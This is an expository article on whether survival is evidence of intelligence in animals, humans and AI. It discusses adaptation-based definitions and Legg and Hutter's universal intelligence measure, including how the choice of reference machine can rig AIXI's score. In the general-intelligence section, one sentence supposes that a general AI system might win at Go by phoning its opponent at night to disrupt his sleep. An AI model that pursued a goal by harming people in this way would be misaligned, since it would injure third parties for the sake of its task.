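# Intelligence and fit to an environment: what survival shows about the competence of animals, humans and AI

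## Why survival is a disputed sign of intelligence

Most accounts of intelligence treat it as the ability of a person, animal or machine to solve problems or learn. Survival is an outcome that depends on the surroundings as well as the survivor. Biologists and AI researchers have nevertheless used survival as evidence of intelligence, and they disagree about how much it can show. A creature may do well in a place because it is clever or because it already suits the place, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

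Suppose someone leaves a bear and a mathematician in a cold forest in October, without equipment. By spring the bear is alive and the mathematician is probably dead. If someone leaves them in the middle of a large city instead, the mathematician rents a room and buys dinner. The bear encounters traffic or police, and within a week it is probably dead or in a cage.

If survival measured intelligence directly, a bear would be more intelligent than a mathematician in the forest and less intelligent in the city, even though neither mind had changed. Few people would accept that surviving better in the forest makes the bear more intelligent, and the mathematician's survival in the city is equally weak evidence that she is. She solves almost none of the problems of living there herself, since other people built the heating, stocked the shops and taught her how to use both.

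Four things can keep a creature alive in cases like these. The first is the ability to solve new problems, which the mathematician would show if she worked out, without instruction, how to keep a fire going with wet wood. The second is existing fit, such as the bear's knowledge of where to look for food and when to look for a den. The third is bodily equipment, such as fur, fat and claws. It is strictly a part of fit, but it needs separate attention because it would help a bear of any intelligence. The fourth is luck or outside help, such as a mild winter or a passing hunter, which can decide the result on its own. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, recounts an American expedition of 1854 that ran out of food in the forests of Panama. Six of its 27 men died, and a British survey team with local guides and canoes rescued the other 21. If we judged the men only by counting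 survivors, we would credit those 21 with a success that was largely their rescuers'.

### The terms

*Adaptedness* is how well an organism's or system's existing traits, skills and knowledge fit a given environment, regardless of how it acquired them. A liver fluke, for example, has a very simple body but is highly adapted to life inside its host. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game. The program is perfectly adapted to that game but can do nothing else.

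*Adaptation* is the process that produces fit to an environment. Biologists usually reserve the word for natural selection, which has given wild mice dark coats on black lava and pale coats on light sand. In a wider sense, it also covers learning within a lifetime and the training and engineering of machines. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, adapted to the game through the equivalent of 45,000 years of play.

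*Adaptability* is the ability to become fit for environments one does not yet fit. A rat shows it when it comes ashore in a strange harbour and learns which local foods are safe. A household robot would show it if it could make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it had never seen.

*General intelligence* is an ability to solve problems or learn skills across many kinds of task and environment. The reference article *General intelligence* gives the example of bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The article also describes a system that lacks general intelligence, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo plans only over legal moves on the board, so it could never learn to improve its chances by phoning its opponent at night to disrupt his sleep, whereas a general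 system might.

The dispute is partly about how broad intelligence must be to count as "general". Chollet, an AI researcher, compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they would be useless on the surface of Venus. He thinks human reasoning is broad in the same limited way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb.

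The *g factor* is the statistical factor that captures the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together. It is different from general intelligence, despite the similar names. In mice, a general factor of this kind accounted for 23–44% of the variation in performance, compared with about 40% in humans, according to *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species. It is unclear whether the same mechanism produces the figure in each species, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out that different algorithms did best on different games in a competition for programs that play many video games. This suggests that the g factor among those programs was weak or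 absent.

A g factor describes a population of test-takers and does not measure how general any one member's intelligence is. A factor found among humans also cannot place a bear and a mathematician on a common scale. Asking which of the two is more intelligent assumes that such a scale exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the linear model of intelligence and finds it throughout discussions of AI progress.

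*Priors* are what a learner brings to a task before meeting it. *What is intelligent life?*, by the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, describes a ground squirrel that freezes when in danger. The response is inborn, and it works because the squirrel's natural predators are sensitive to movement. Engineers wrote the priors of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

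A *novel environment* is one for which neither evolution, learning nor training has specifically prepared the animal, person or machine being tested. A busy road is such an environment for the squirrel, which freezes in front of cars too. For machines, Chollet distinguishes a situation that is new only to the system from one that is also new to its developer. A game level can be new to a program even though the developer owns the software that generates such levels and has trained the program on thousands of them. A task tests the machine separately from its developer's foresight only if it is new to both.

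### From survival to intelligence, step by step

A *survival test* is any test that infers intelligence from staying alive, persisting or staying solvent in an environment, real or simulated. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. The creature stayed alive in its environment.
2. That environment held problems that kill whoever fails to solve them.
3. The creature therefore solved those problems.
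4. Solving problems is what intelligence consists in, so the creature is intelligent.

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) explicitly treats passing natural selection as a sign that a subject is intelligent enough to operate on its own. It simplifies natural selection to a queue outside a room. Members of a species enter one at a time and answer a critical question. Those who answer wrongly vanish, and the species passes as soon as one member survives. The paper measures the species' intelligence by how many members fail before then, with fewer failures meaning greater intelligence.

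Counting failures is a sensible guard against luck. If a question has a thousand possible answers and every individual guesses independently, about 999 will die on average before one survives, so the species rightly scores badly. But the count can't distinguish intelligence from existing fit. A species born with the right answer scores zero failures, and so does a species whose first member works it out.

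The third step is the weak point, because it is unclear who or what "solved" the problem. A bear survives the cold of January because it inherited a solution that natural selection produced over a great many generations, not because it solved the problem itself. Chollet makes a parallel point about chess. No human is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and the skill is good evidence of that ability. It is poor evidence in a machine, because engineers can produce the same skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. What survival shows about intelligence likewise depends on how the individual came to be able to survive.

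The first step is also unclear about who or what survived. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) measures survival by the persistence of whole lineages. A lineage can last for hundreds of millions of years while most of its members die young, so evidence about lineages does not settle anything about the individual in the forest.

### Where fit replaces ability, and where it hides it

The case that lineages can survive without intelligence is strong. Horseshoe crabs have persisted with little change of form for over 450 million years, which Klotz puts at roughly 1,500 times the age of *Homo sapiens*. Cyanobacteria, which have no nervous system, go back at least 2.7 billion years. When an asteroid impact wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, eat a wide range of foods, and live in burrows or water. Klotz considers it significant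 that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because intelligence may be missing from the list only because nobody measured it, and no animal of that period had the kind of intelligence that might have foreseen the impact.

OpenAI Five shows that a machine can succeed through a close fit to the games it has practised. It beat top human players at Dota 2, but in a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

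Ability can even lower the odds of survival. National Geographic's *When It Pays To Be Dumb* describes an experiment in which researchers bred one line of flies to learn better than normal and another to learn worse, then made the larvae of each line compete with ordinary larvae for yeast. The larvae of the good learners were more likely to die before adulthood than those of the bad learners, so ranking the two lines by survival would have put the worse learners first. A single experiment with one food doesn't establish a general rule, and *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports the opposite relation in the wild.

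The reverse error is to read a poor fit as a lack of ability, and people make it about bears as well as mathematicians. Scientific American's *The Average Bear Is Smarter Than You Thought* reports that psychologists using a method from primate research found that bears can tell different quantities apart, which suggests that they have more than instinct. Even results like these may understate what bears can do. In National Geographic's account of an experiment with coloured dots, the bear biologist Dave Garshelis, who took no part in it, objected that the task relied on sight and deprived the bears of smell, the main sense they use to make decisions. He suspected that they would have done better with scents. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* argues more generally that the tasks researchers choose for animals tend to favour human strengths.

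The mathematician may be able to work out how to trap a hare after a month of failed attempts, but she would die of hunger or cold long before then. Her death would show that she lacked the knowledge when she arrived, but very little about how fast she could have acquired it.

### Three answers

One view is that intelligence cannot be separated from fit to an environment. Klotz and the much earlier *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* hold that intelligence is always relative to a situation, so to call a creature intelligent is to judge how it copes with particular circumstances. On this view, whether a bear or a mathematician is more intelligent depends on the environment they are in.

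Other works, including *General intelligence*, reply that some minds succeed far outside the conditions that shaped them. Our ancestors did not need to land a probe on Mars or prove Fermat's Last Theorem to survive, yet humans have done both. Inherited fit to the savanna cannot explain that range, so humans must have some further ability.

Chollet takes a middle position, that intelligence can be partly separated from fit to an environment. An examiner can control for the subject's prior knowledge and experience, then test the subject in an unfamiliar environment. The result holds only for the range of tasks in the test.

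Much of the disagreement is about how to explain what humans have achieved. Henrich, an anthropologist, argues that the tools and know-how people depend on accumulate over generations of learning from others, and are not mainly the work of individual brains. If he is right, Mars probes are evidence of what humans can do with that accumulated knowledge, and it remains an open question how well one human mind would do without it.

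### What a separating design has to do

To tell ability from fit, a study has to vary one and hold the other constant, for example by testing the same subject in different environments. The forest case does not separate the two because it uses only two environments, and each is home to one of the subjects. Moving both subjects to a salt marsh, a desert island and an abandoned mine would be more informative, since neither would have a home advantage.

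Henrich (2016), in *How did humans spread to all ecosystems?*, imagines a contest in which a troop of capuchin monkeys and a group of office colleagues parachute into a remote African forest without equipment, and the team with more survivors after a year wins. Capuchins come from the Americas, so neither team knows the forest, but Henrich still expects the monkeys to win. However, their bodies are suited to life in trees, and a good test needs tasks in which a subject's body gives no advantage. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also objects that unless a tester can cover every possible environment, the selection will bias the score. Average scores can mislead too, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show with two imaginary agents that have the same mean score. One solves nearly all the easy problems and few of the hard ones, while the other fails every problem in one domain,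 easy or hard.

The alternative is to vary preparation while holding ability fixed. For example, one of two mathematicians of similar talent could live with local foragers for a year before both are left in the forest. If only the trained one survives, preparation made the difference, and survival in that forest is a poor guide to talent. This design suits machines well because an engineer can copy a learning program exactly and give the copies different amounts of training. Chollet's example is a simple table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in its memory. More data can raise its performance on the task to any level, but its ability to generalise stays the same because the matching rule fixes it. With people and animals, the design also assumes that training leaves the ability unchanged, but a year of hard learning may improve it.

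## Defining intelligence as adaptation to the environment

If intelligence were simply adaptation to the environment, it would be easy to infer intelligence from survival. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, and the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, both define it roughly this way. The idea is popular among specialists. *On the universal definition of intelligence* cites a 2018 survey in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight other definitions.

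However, Sternberg and Wang mean different things by "adaptation". Sternberg means behaviour that helps a species or its genes to survive. Wang means a way of dealing with problems, which can be intelligent even if it fails completely.

### A clever species that destroys itself

Sternberg notes that almost every definition of intelligence mentions some form of adaptation to one's surroundings, but the tests measure cognitive skills such as vocabulary, inductive reasoning and memory. He argues that nobody has shown these skills to be adaptive in the biological sense. He therefore uses a separate term, *adaptive intelligence*, for intelligence used for biological adaptation. In humans, this adaptation always happens within a culture.

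Sternberg takes an example from the Superman comics. The people of Krypton ignore a scientist, Jor-El, who warns them that their planet is about to explode, and nearly all of them die. Sternberg holds that letting this happen would be unintelligent under any definition of intelligence as adaptation, however well the Kryptonians scored on their own tests. He thinks humans are behaving in much the same way. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the 20th century, while people built nuclear weapons, overused antibiotics and polluted the air on a scale that he links to 4.2 million deaths a year.

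Sternberg accepts that greed and short-term thinking may explain all this, and that general intelligence may have little to do with it. But he argues that adaptive intelligence does, because by definition it requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes to survive. In an earlier theory, he added wisdom to the analytical, creative and practical skills that make up intelligence. He now considers this compromise only partly successful, because someone who brilliantly designed and delivered a weapon that ended civilisation could still get a high overall score.

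A definition of intelligence based on survival alone would make cockroaches very intelligent, because they have existed for roughly 300 million years. Sternberg avoids this by distinguishing *narrow adaptation*, which is changing oneself to fit the environment, from *broad adaptation*, which also includes changing the environment and finding or creating a new one. In a cold forest, growing thicker fur is narrow adaptation, while broad adaptation also includes building a hut or walking south. Cockroaches have little ability to change their environment or to find or create a new one, so they rank low if intelligence is defined as broad adaptation.

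This gives the right answer about cockroaches, but only by adding a second standard, under which they rank low because of what they cannot do, even though they survive extremely well. Jor-El's case raises a similar difficulty. He understood the danger and died with everyone else, so if the survival of the species decides who is intelligent, he was no more intelligent than the people who ignored his warning. Sternberg could answer that the warning was the kind of behaviour that might have saved Krypton, but that would judge Jor-El by what he tried to do with what he knew, not by who survived.

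Sternberg also asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. Even if adaptation is its only purpose, an animal can be intelligent and still fail to adapt, just as a hawk shut in a dark cave still has sharp eyes although it can't see. Sternberg warns that height goes along with many kinds of success without being intelligence. The same warning applies to survival, since animals with thick fur are more likely to survive a cold winter, and thick fur isn't intelligence either.

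### Adapting as an attempt

Wang's short definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has what it needs, mainly time, to carry the procedure out. A program that sorts a list normally has both, so Wang does not consider it intelligent.

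An intelligent system has to work with limited knowledge and resources. Its speed and memory are finite, so it must ration them. It works in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer can come too late to be useful. It is also open, meaning that its tasks aren't limited to those it already knows how to do. The mathematician in the forest is in this position. She can't consider every possible shelter before dark, the rain may start while she is still building, and her problems aren't limited to ones she has studied.

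Under these conditions, no method can guarantee success. Wang therefore specifies that adaptation is "the attempt, not the consequence". A system uses its past experience to predict the future and adjust its behaviour, but this helps only if the future resembles the past in the relevant ways. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, traces the point to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody can prove that nature will carry on as before. If the definition required success, an unforeseeable change in the weather could make someone unintelligent after the event, even though she would have reasoned the same way in good weather.

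Suppose the mathematician sees hare tracks along the same bank on three mornings and sets a snare there. Heavy snow then drives the hares elsewhere, and she goes hungry. She has still adapted in Wang's sense, because her experience supported the decision. If she had caught a hare by setting the snare in a random place, she would not have adapted. Wang's standard therefore judges an attempt by how well it uses the evidence available at the time.

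Wang adds that adaptation, in his sense, happens within a single system's lifetime and depends on its experience. In evolution, by contrast, changes arise independently of experience, and selection later keeps some of them. The opposite of intelligence is therefore a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. Instinct is often the better option, because it is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither instinct nor intelligence works. Intelligence has the advantage only when conditions change, but not too fast or too radically.

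*A General Theory of Intelligence* puts this in simple mathematical terms. Let *C*(*t*) be a system's ability to solve practical problems at time *t*. For a purely instinctive system, *C* is a horizontal line. For a system that learns at a steady rate,

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *rt*,

where *C*₀ is its starting ability and *r* is how much it gains per unit of time. The slope *r* indicates the system's intelligence.

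A survival test only shows whether *C* is above the level that the environment requires. In a hypothetical forest that requires 50 points, the bear starts at 80 and gains one point a month, while the mathematician starts at 10 and gains eight. The bear passes on the first day. The mathematician would need five months to reach 50, and she would die before then. The test therefore ranks the bear higher because it started with a higher *C*, even though the mathematician's *C* has a steeper slope.

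The slope does not fit well with the claim that adaptation is only an attempt, because a rising slope is a kind of success. When the snow spoils the mathematician's plan, she gets no better at catching hares, although she has adapted in Wang's sense. The slope is therefore a reliable sign of intelligence only over many attempts, in an environment regular enough for learning to improve results.

### How much success should count

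Observers usually have to infer effort from results because they cannot see it directly. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) propose going further by giving success at tasks a more prominent place in the definition itself. They agree with Wang that thriving alone is little evidence of intelligence. What they call "Resilient Idiots", such as nematode worms and shellfish that never move, thrive because their goals are simple and their surroundings are stable. But they think Wang's definition risks excluding two kinds of system that are clearly intelligent.

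A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Bees, for instance, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and tracking their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" might be a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed himself. The mathematician is another example. Crosby and Shevlin consider most modern people to be Fragile Geniuses, because they would struggle to find food or treat an injury without the knowledge and technology of their culture.

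The bee is a doubtful case. Crosby and Shevlin describe an expert's resilience as a hard-won achievement, but much of the bee's resilience comes from natural selection. A bee learns where particular landmarks are, but it does not have to work out how to navigate by polarised light. If we call it intelligent just because it inherited sophisticated equipment, we again confuse ability with existing fit.

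An experienced doctor who has stopped learning may still diagnose difficult illnesses by methods she knows thoroughly. Most people would call her present skill intelligent. Wang can give her credit for having acquired those methods, but it is less clear that he can call her present skill intelligent.

The composer who fails to buy food is less of a problem for Wang than Crosby and Shevlin suggest. No one knows a procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge on the task that matters to him. His failure to buy food would be decisive only if everyone had to be judged by whether they stay alive, and Wang's definition does not single out survival as a goal.

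### Whether bacteria would count as intelligent

Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* judges definitions by four criteria, which Wang had already borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would not resemble the everyday concept. Carnap considered definitions judged by these criteria more or less satisfactory rather than true or false, so one odd case does not refute them.

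Chen finds the adaptation view simple and thinks testers can make it exact. For example, they could train a person and an AI system to recognise faces in Japan, then test both in Kenya. His main objection, which he takes from Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024), is that the definition is too broad. Bacteria adapt to their surroundings, and some viruses can infect several host species. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can withstand freezing temperatures and high pressure. Small jumping spiders use different movements to catch different prey. All of these cope with varied conditions, but people usually credit them with little or no intelligence. Chen also repeats Gignac and Szodorai's example of bird migration, a successful adaptation that is partly inborn. He concludes that adaptation is more a result of intelligence than a definition of it.

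These examples count against the definition if "adaptation" means any good fit to an environment. Wang's definition avoids most of them because it requires an individual to change through its own experience. When a population of bacteria becomes resistant to a drug, the change comes from mutation and selection, which he excludes. A single bacterium can switch on genes for digesting a new sugar, but it inherited the switch, which works the same way each time. A virus's range of hosts and a tardigrade's ability to withstand cold are not learned either.

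A jumping spider is acting on instinct if each type of prey triggers a fixed routine. But if an individual spider changes its tactics after they fail, Wang would have to call it intelligent to some degree, which seems reasonable. The same distinction applies to migration. A bird's inborn tendency to fly south in autumn is instinct, while anything it learns about the route from earlier journeys is intelligence.

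Chen also objects that adaptation is always relative to an existing environment, so the definition neglects planning for future conditions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who judges intelligence by present fit. It is weaker against Wang, who describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations. Someone who stacks firewood in October because she remembers last winter is adapting in his sense. His definition applies less easily to planning for something nobody has ever experienced, such as the explosion of one's planet. It allows for such planning, since a system can reason from what it knows about other things, but it provides little basis for judging one such plan better than another.

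Narrowing the definition makes it harder to apply. Chen considers a different restriction, that an adaptation must be based on the individual's beliefs and desires, and rejects it because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test. Wang's restriction has a milder form of the same problem, because an observer has to find out whether a behaviour came from inheritance or experience and cannot tell which from the animal's survival. Intelligence in Wang's sense is close to adaptability, whereas survival is mostly evidence of adaptedness, so accepting his definition gives no reason to trust a survival test more than before.

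### Persistence over geological time

Klotz uses the term "situative" for intelligence that is always relative to a situation. He asks whether general intelligence has been good for the species that has it, and applies the most extreme survival test, how long a kind of organism lasts before extinction. He chooses this measure because it applies to all living things and does not favour clever ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, far less time than cyanobacteria, horseshoe crabs, sharks (over 400 million years) or crocodilians (about 250 million years).

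Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The worst, 252 million years ago, killed about 81% of marine species and 70% of land vertebrate species, and small animals with flexible needs did best. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range most consistently helped groups survive. Mammals' brains grew larger only after the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, as mammals moved into niches the dinosaurs had left empty. Klotz takes this as a sign that intelligence helps animals exploit opportunities after a catastrophe rather than survive it.

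The evidence about cognition is weaker than the evidence about body size or range. Researchers have to estimate the mental abilities of extinct animals from brain size relative to body size, which Klotz admits is an imperfect guide. His list of extinct animals with complex behaviour also includes ammonites, because they had complicated mechanisms for controlling buoyancy, but these are features of the body and not evidence of how clever ammonites were.

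Klotz's record could mean that intelligence has little survival value or that persistence does not measure intelligence. It supports the second reading much more strongly, because cyanobacteria have persisted so long without a nervous system.

To show that intelligence has little value, Klotz would have to compare otherwise similar lineages that had more or less of it. A list of long-lived lineages doesn't provide this comparison, because most lineages that died out also lacked general intelligence. If a thousand unintelligent lineages begin and 990 become extinct, the ten that remain will be ancient and unintelligent, but we can't learn from them whether intelligence would have saved any of the others. General intelligence is also so recent that no ancient lineage could have had it throughout its history, so it would be missing from the list however useful it was. Our species has existed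 for only 300,000 years so far and may have a long time left. Klotz accepts that the experiment is at an early stage, and says that even another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence for the value of intelligence.

He has better evidence in a comparison of living mammals by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016), who found that species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. This is because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, so a population recovers slowly from losses. The study does compare larger-brained species with smaller-brained ones, but it mainly shows the disadvantages of growing a large brain at a time when humans are the main threat to many of these species. A mammal that breeds slowly may be in danger from hunters however intelligently it behaves.

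### A whole lineage against a single species

Klotz's claim that horseshoe crabs have lasted 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* compares a group of related species with a single species. He calls his measure "species persistence" but defines it by how long a lineage endures. His figure for horseshoe crabs covers the genus *Limulus* and its relatives, and cyanobacteria are an entire phylum.

A fair comparison would match species with species or group with group, but Klotz gives no age for any single species of horseshoe crab. The genus *Homo* is more than two million years old, and using it would cut the ratio from 1,500 to little more than 200. The gap disappears if we go back far enough. Humans, like every other living thing, have ancestors that were alive when the first horseshoe crabs were, and descendants of those ancestors survived all five great mass extinctions.

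Klotz could reply that these ancestors were not generally intelligent, so only the period since the trait appeared is relevant. That is reasonable, but it leaves him with a single case that is still in progress. His long survival records also depend on organisms keeping roughly the same form, as some sulphur bacteria have for about 2.3 billion years. Our ancestors kept changing, and Klotz counts only the time since the latest species appeared. This way of measuring persistence favours lineages that stay the same, which is almost the opposite of favouring those that adapt.

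Klotz's remaining argument, which doesn't depend on how long anything has lasted, is what he calls the *existential risk paradox*. General intelligence, he argues, seems to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species that has it. This is too strong if it means that only clever animals can ruin themselves, since deer on an island without predators can eat all their food and starve. But humans may be able to endanger their whole species, which a herd of deer can't do.

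Klotz infers from facts such as nuclear weapons and climate change that intelligence may be bad for survival. Sternberg looks at much the same facts and infers that a species that behaves this way is short of intelligence. Some people have suggested that no aliens have visited Earth because advanced civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Sternberg objects that intelligence is adaptive by definition, so it cannot be fatal.

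This disagreement is about how to use a word, so new fossils would not settle it. But Sternberg's usage does badly on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness. Researchers can investigate whether intelligent species last longer, but if "intelligent" already means "good at lasting", the answer is yes by definition. To find out whether intelligence helps a species to survive, they need some way of recognising it other than survival. Klotz's definition also fits poorly with his own argument. He blames the danger on a capacity for abstract reasoning that produces both physics and nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with his view that intelligence is only an evaluation of behaviour in a given situation.

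## Mathematical measures of intelligence across environments

One way to recognise intelligence without relying on survival in a particular place is to combine results from many places into one score. Knowing its own forest helps a bear little if that forest is only one of a thousand tests. Several researchers have proposed formulas for such a score. Most of the formulas cannot be calculated exactly, but anyone who uses one has to state which environments count and by how much.

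### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter compared many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. Legg and Hutter mention survival only to point out that if it were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

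In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Like food in dog training, the reward indicates the goal without using language. The total reward from any one environment cannot exceed 1. A survival test fits this model. Suppose an agent in a forest receives 1/180 for each day it stays alive during a 180-day winter. A bear that lasts the whole winter collects 1, and a mathematician who dies after nine days collects 0.05.

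Universal intelligence adds up results like these over a vast range of environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far.
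- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of length.
- Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards total at most 1.
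- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern a string has by the length of the shortest program that can print it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string is likely to produce it. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition has to specify an idealised computer, called the *reference machine*.

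The weights in the formula must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

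An agent can apply Occam's razor correctly and still die. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will say "Yes" every time, but in the 13th round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. The example supports Wang's view that adaptation is an attempt rather than a result. The universal measure gives such a trap little weight because an environment with a special rule for round 13 takes a longer program to describe.

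The measure doesn't seem to tie intelligence to any one environment, because an agent can't score well by mastering only one. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess, but chess is one term in the sum, and it gets little reward in most other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. It usually repeats the best action so far and tries a random one 10% of the time. The basic learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess but have higher universal intelligence, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. By the same reasoning, surviving in a forest would add very little to a bear's score. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

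But testing an agent across many environments does not separate ability from fit, because the score depends only on how well the agent performs, not on how it came to perform well. Legg and Hutter say that they would give full credit to an agent that looked up all its answers in an absurdly large table. Such an agent would fit a great many environments without having worked anything out. In practice, no table could be large enough to cover so many environments, so a high score would still be good evidence of ability.

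No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. For example, a tester could generate many random programs, treat each as an environment, and average the agent's results. This makes the measure usable, but the result depends on how the tester generates the programs.

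### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments: a forest, a city and a salt marsh. Agent A does very well in the forest and badly elsewhere, while agent B is mediocre everywhere.

| | Forest | City | Marsh | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

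With equal weights, B is more intelligent. If the forest has a weight of 0.8, A is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. A overtakes B when the forest has more than three sevenths (about 43%) of the total weight.

Weighting environments by simplicity still involves a choice of weights, because the length of each environment's shortest program depends on the reference machine. If the shortest program for the forest has 10 bits on one machine and the programs for the city and the marsh have 13 each, the forest gets eight times the weight of either, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another machine might have a built-in command for making cities, so that the city takes 10 bits and the forest and the marsh take 13. A's score then falls to 0.27, and B leads again.

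Legg and Hutter recognised this problem and had a partial defence. Any universal computer can simulate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine changes the complexity of any environment by no more than that program's length. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a translation program of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they did not prove it.

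*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify weighting those environments by simplicity.

### Rigging the reference machine

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter by studying AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more likely. It updates these beliefs as it observes the world, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence if its initial beliefs and the weights in the test come from the same reference machine.

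Without that condition, the guarantee disappears. Leike and Hutter prove three results, using a slightly wider class of environments than the original definition and giving less weight to later rewards. Each holds for any margin of error above zero, however small:

- For any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0, although other agents score almost 1.
- For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.
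- For any reference machine used for scoring, there is a version of AIXI, built on a different machine, that gets almost the lowest possible score.

The proof that AIXI can score almost 0 uses an environment designed around AIXI's first action. An agent that starts with that action never gets any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward from then on. The proof also uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divides the rest among all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The test still includes every computable environment, but this one almost entirely determines the score.

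Leike and Hutter use what they call a *dogmatic prior* to build a version of AIXI that does badly. They pick any routine and give AIXI a prior that makes it very probable that departing from the routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets the evidence that would correct the prior. An animal with an inborn terror of open ground could be in the same position. If it found enough berries in its thicket to get by, it would never learn that the meadow was safe and full of food.

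Deep Blue is a program, so it has nearly the highest possible universal intelligence on some reference machine. The same would be true of a bear if a program could reproduce its behaviour. The choice of reference machine therefore has the same role as the choice between a forest and a city in an ordinary survival test.

An older theorem, which still holds, shows that Kolmogorov complexity changes only by a limited amount between reference machines. Leike and Hutter prove that no such guarantee covers AIXI or the intelligence score. They do not prove that every change of machine upsets the ranking, or that any machine people would normally choose has these effects. They call the machines in their proofs "unnatural".

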